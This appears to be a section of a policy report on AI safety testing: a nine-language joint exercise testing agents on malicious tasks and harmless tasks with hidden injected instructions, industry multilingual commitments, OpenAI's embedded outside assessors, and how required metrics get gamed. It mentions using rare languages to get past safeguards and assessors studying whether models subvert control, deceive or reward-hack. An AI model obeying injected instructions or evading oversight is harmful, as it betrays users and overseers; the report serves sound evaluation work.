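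The third exercise tested agents in several languages. The network released the results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025), so the models tested are now old. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

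The teams gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. The rest were harmless requests that a careless agent could mishandle, for example by posting a batch of messages without noticing that one contained a password. People then read the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer in all of the roughly 2,800 attempts and marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

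Even here the testers had to adapt chat tests, because there were too few public tasks for agents. They turned questions such as "how can I do this" into instructions to do it, and wrote simulated tools for these tasks. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud.

The larger agent, Model A, passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one, Model B, passed 14% to 35%. The best pass rates in the earlier exercise, which used conversations, were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are less safe than chatbots.

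Language mattered less than the choice of model. The two agents' combined pass rate was about 40% in English and 37% in Hindi. Model A did somewhat better in English than in other languages, but Model B did not. The testers ran each task only once. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the testers could detect only large differences between languages.

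Kenya's institute marked the Kiswahili results:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Model A passed | Model B passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 93 | 33% | 13% |
| Harmless request with a hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 79% | 32% |
| Harmless request that is easy to mishandle | 25 | 72% | 28% |
| All tasks | 156 | 51% | 20% |

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If each kind of task had counted equally, Model A would have scored 61% with no change in its behaviour. The French team concluded that testers should report scores for each kind separately.

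Passing also depends on more than safety. On harmless requests, an agent failed if it refused or couldn't work the tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended this way. Some agents passed the tasks with hidden instructions only because they treated the instruction as ordinary text, and an agent that understood more might have obeyed it.

### What the testers learned about translation and grading

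Translating a task for an agent is harder than translating a question, because the task has to match the tools. If a translator changes a person's name in the request but not in the simulated database, the agent can't find the person. In one Hindi task, an agent translated the names into English and failed, while another left them unchanged and succeeded. The testers also had to decide which parts of the code a programmer in each country would write in the local language. Machine translation gave most teams a first draft, but people had to check it, and they couldn't test every translated function.

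Local details also had to change. Kenya's fraud tasks mentioned the mobile payment service M-Pesa, which the Hindi version replaced with Airtel Money.

Two language models also graded the attempts. People disagreed with the better model on 15% to 36% of attempts, depending on the language. Seah and colleagues report 23% to 41% for the other model, but their appendix gives 44% and 52% for the two halves of the Hindi test. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually more lenient than people. When grading an agent told to move money out of stolen accounts, for example, they classified the request as harmless.

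The testers caused some of this themselves. They had asked the grading models to work out what kind of task each agent faced, though the testers already knew. The French team wrote a version without this question, an improvement that takes little effort and works in any language.

The UK, the EU and Australia ran separate hacking exercises to find out how much testing is enough. They gave two agents at least 2.5 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts per task. Success rates stopped rising before one million tokens, and ten attempts gave hardly more certainty than five. Testing those two agents could therefore have cost less than half as much. The saving may not hold for newer agents that keep working on a problem for much longer.

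The exercise shifted some effort, since public employees in nine administrations spent time on agents and on languages such as Telugu. It put little pressure on developers because the network didn't name the models, so a company whose agent passed a fifth of the tasks in Kiswahili lost no customers over it. Anonymity suited a project meant to improve methods, but a government that wanted companies to do better in Kiswahili would have to publish their names.

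### The New Delhi commitments

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian firms made a public promise about languages when they signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Fortune (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary.

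One of the two commitments, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", concerns the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The quoted wording specifies no languages or deadline. Because it refers to effectiveness, a company could test whether its chatbot answers farmers' questions correctly in Hindi without testing whether it refuses dangerous ones.

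A company that signs the commitment gets good publicity immediately and loses little if it then does nothing. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the commitment a massive step forward but worry that it could become a "box-checking exercise". They want evaluators to be independent of the companies, and companies to publish detailed results regularly. They also warn against translating English tests. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a translated health test might have no questions about it. They think a better model is Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built with Indian community health workers, who knew what words patients use and how long patients want answers to be.

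The clearest follow-up is the brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The Frontier Model Forum published it in July 2026 and cites the commitments as a recognition of the problem. The brief advises developers to:

- sort languages into tiers, with full testing for some, basic testing for others and a minimum standard of safety for the rest
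- have native speakers attempt the attacks
- check automated graders separately in every language
- report results by language, type of harm and method of attack, along with how often the graders disagreed.

This is much more specific than the pledge, but it is still only advice. The brief doesn't specify which languages belong in which tier, or which companies follow any of its advice.

The brief also covers only two groups of risks: advanced cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That choice fits the view that ideas of harm decide what gets tested, but it also fits the companies' own interests. Someone who uses Hausa to get past a model's safeguards could build a weapon that threatens people anywhere, while a chatbot that encourages self-harm in Hausa mainly threatens Hausa speakers. The Forum recommends covering more languages in tests of deliberate attacks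 because an attacker can choose any language, even one that few people use.

Funding alone will also not produce these tests, because each language requires people who both speak it natively and understand a subject such as biological weapons. Export controls may restrict who can read the questions, and every translator or translation service is another way for dangerous details to leak.

MLCommons has made more visible progress on everyday harms. Its AILuminate benchmark began with text only and now also tests text combined with images. The Forum reports that the benchmark covers 12 types of harm in English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned. The Forum does not connect this expansion with the New Delhi pledge.

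### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Companies can also let outsiders examine their tests. In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the terms of one of them, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares all four:

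| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
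| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, without payment |

Transluce's review is the most directly relevant to what gets measured because it covers the tests themselves. An assessor who reviews the scope of a company's tests, rather than only rerunning them to confirm a score, can point out what the company never tried to measure.

Transluce has published the conditions of its access to OpenAI's models. From early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read their private reasoning. They can also see selected tests and many records from earlier training and testing. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models. The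 full version of the report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI had argued for outside assessment a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), saying that it helps to "validate safety claims, protect against blind spots, and increase transparency". The researcher who leads this work at OpenAI now says outside assessors have deep access, including to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

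Critics think OpenAI has broken its promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks talking to employees matters because "they tell you what you're missing". Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

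Mowshowitz considers the four assessors credible and is glad that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he thinks the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are better than some earlier ones. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026). Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

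Six weeks is short, however. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

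OpenAI's incentive is mostly reputational, since a good report could earn it trust and a bad one could embarrass it. Because OpenAI controls access, it could reduce that risk by showing assessors only its best tests. Transluce's main protection is that it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A long list of refusals would itself be informative. No results are available yet, so there is no evidence that the assessments have changed what OpenAI tests.

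If they do, they will probably move effort towards agents and long training runs. Someone reviewing scope could ask why a company has few tests in Hausa or in speech, but the behaviours that Transluce names are deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of a company's internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and alignment. These are expensive to assess, so embedded assessment does counter the preference for cheap tests, but it leaves the choice of harms largely unchanged.

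### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring particular kinds of tests. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. Under the code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, developers are expected to test in whichever media are relevant to a risk and to give a model the tools and scaffolding needed to measure its capabilities. A developer would have trouble justifying tests that use only typed questions and answers for a model that people use as an agent.

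The code ties these duties to a short list of large-scale dangers, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under the code, poor safeguards in Hausa would matter much more if they helped someone build a weapon than if they only left Hausa speakers with worse advice. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators but makes exceptions, including for a developer that has looked for qualified ones and found none. That exception could apply often when the evaluation needs a rare combination of language and expertise.

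The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted voluntary guidelines for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Better benchmarking practice would make existing scores more trustworthy, but the guidelines improve the kind of test that is already easiest to run and do little for tests that need native speakers or weeks of observation.

### Keeping a required measure from becoming the next easy target

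Any required measure gives companies an incentive to raise their score in whatever way takes the least effort, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. If regulators required a safety score averaged over ten languages, a developer could raise it by working on the languages where improvement was easiest.

Yong and colleagues propose reporting the worst score as well as the average. Suppose raising a model's safety score by one point takes a week in English and five weeks in Hausa. If regulators judge the developer by its average score, it will spend all its time on English. If they judge it by the lower score and Hausa is behind, only work on Hausa helps. Judging by the lower score removes the temptation to neglect the harder language, but only where someone can measure safety in Hausa reasonably well. It doesn't help with harms that nobody knows how to score.

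Worst-case reporting also has a statistical flaw that could lead developers to test fewer languages. If a model is exactly 90% safe in every language and testers use 150 prompts in each, the lowest of five scores will be about 87% on average, and the lowest of 20 will be about 85%, through chance alone. A developer that tests more languages will therefore tend to look worse even if its model is just as safe. Developers could also drop their worst language from the list. To prevent this, regulators would have to set the list themselves and require enough prompts per language to keep chance from deciding the result.

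Reporting every combination separately, as the Frontier Model Forum advises, makes it harder to hide a failure in an average, but it also multiplies the work. Ten languages, 12 types of harm and two methods of attack make 240 combinations, and 150 replies for each would mean 36,000 replies to grade. Grading only ten per combination would be manageable, but most of the individual results would be too uncertain to use.

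A coverage statement is cheaper, costing almost nothing to write. The developer lists the languages, media, task lengths and formats it tested, and those it didn't. A government deciding whether to buy the model could then at least see that it hadn't been tested in Hausa, for example. But developers might fill the gaps as cheaply as possible, with a few hundred machine-translated prompts. A useful statement would therefore also give the number of prompts that native speakers wrote, the share of replies that people graded and how well the graders agreed.

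Fixed tests also leak into training data. The Frontier Model Forum points out that most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones, so a model that has seen the English answers may do well on the Hausa version too. It recommends keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly. Outside assessment faces a similar problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible if the company fixes the underlying fault. If it trains the model only on the reported examples, the published result will make the model look better than it is, and assessors would need new examples to tell the difference.

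Changing the assessors and letting them choose what to test would make a company's preparations less useful. Suppose a company sells a model in 40 languages and has neglected safety in ten of them. An auditor who picks five languages at random has about a 78% chance of including at least one neglected language, at an eighth of the cost of testing all 40. If failing has consequences, a company that can't predict the choice has to work on safety in every language. Under OpenAI's current arrangement, by contrast, the company chose the four assessors and agreed the subjects with them in advance.

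A random choice would also require finding native speakers at short notice. The Frontier Model Forum considers government safety institutes natural partners for this, and Kenya's institute has already shown in a joint exercise that it can write and grade agent tests in Kiswahili. None of the other participants came from a country where many people speak Hausa.
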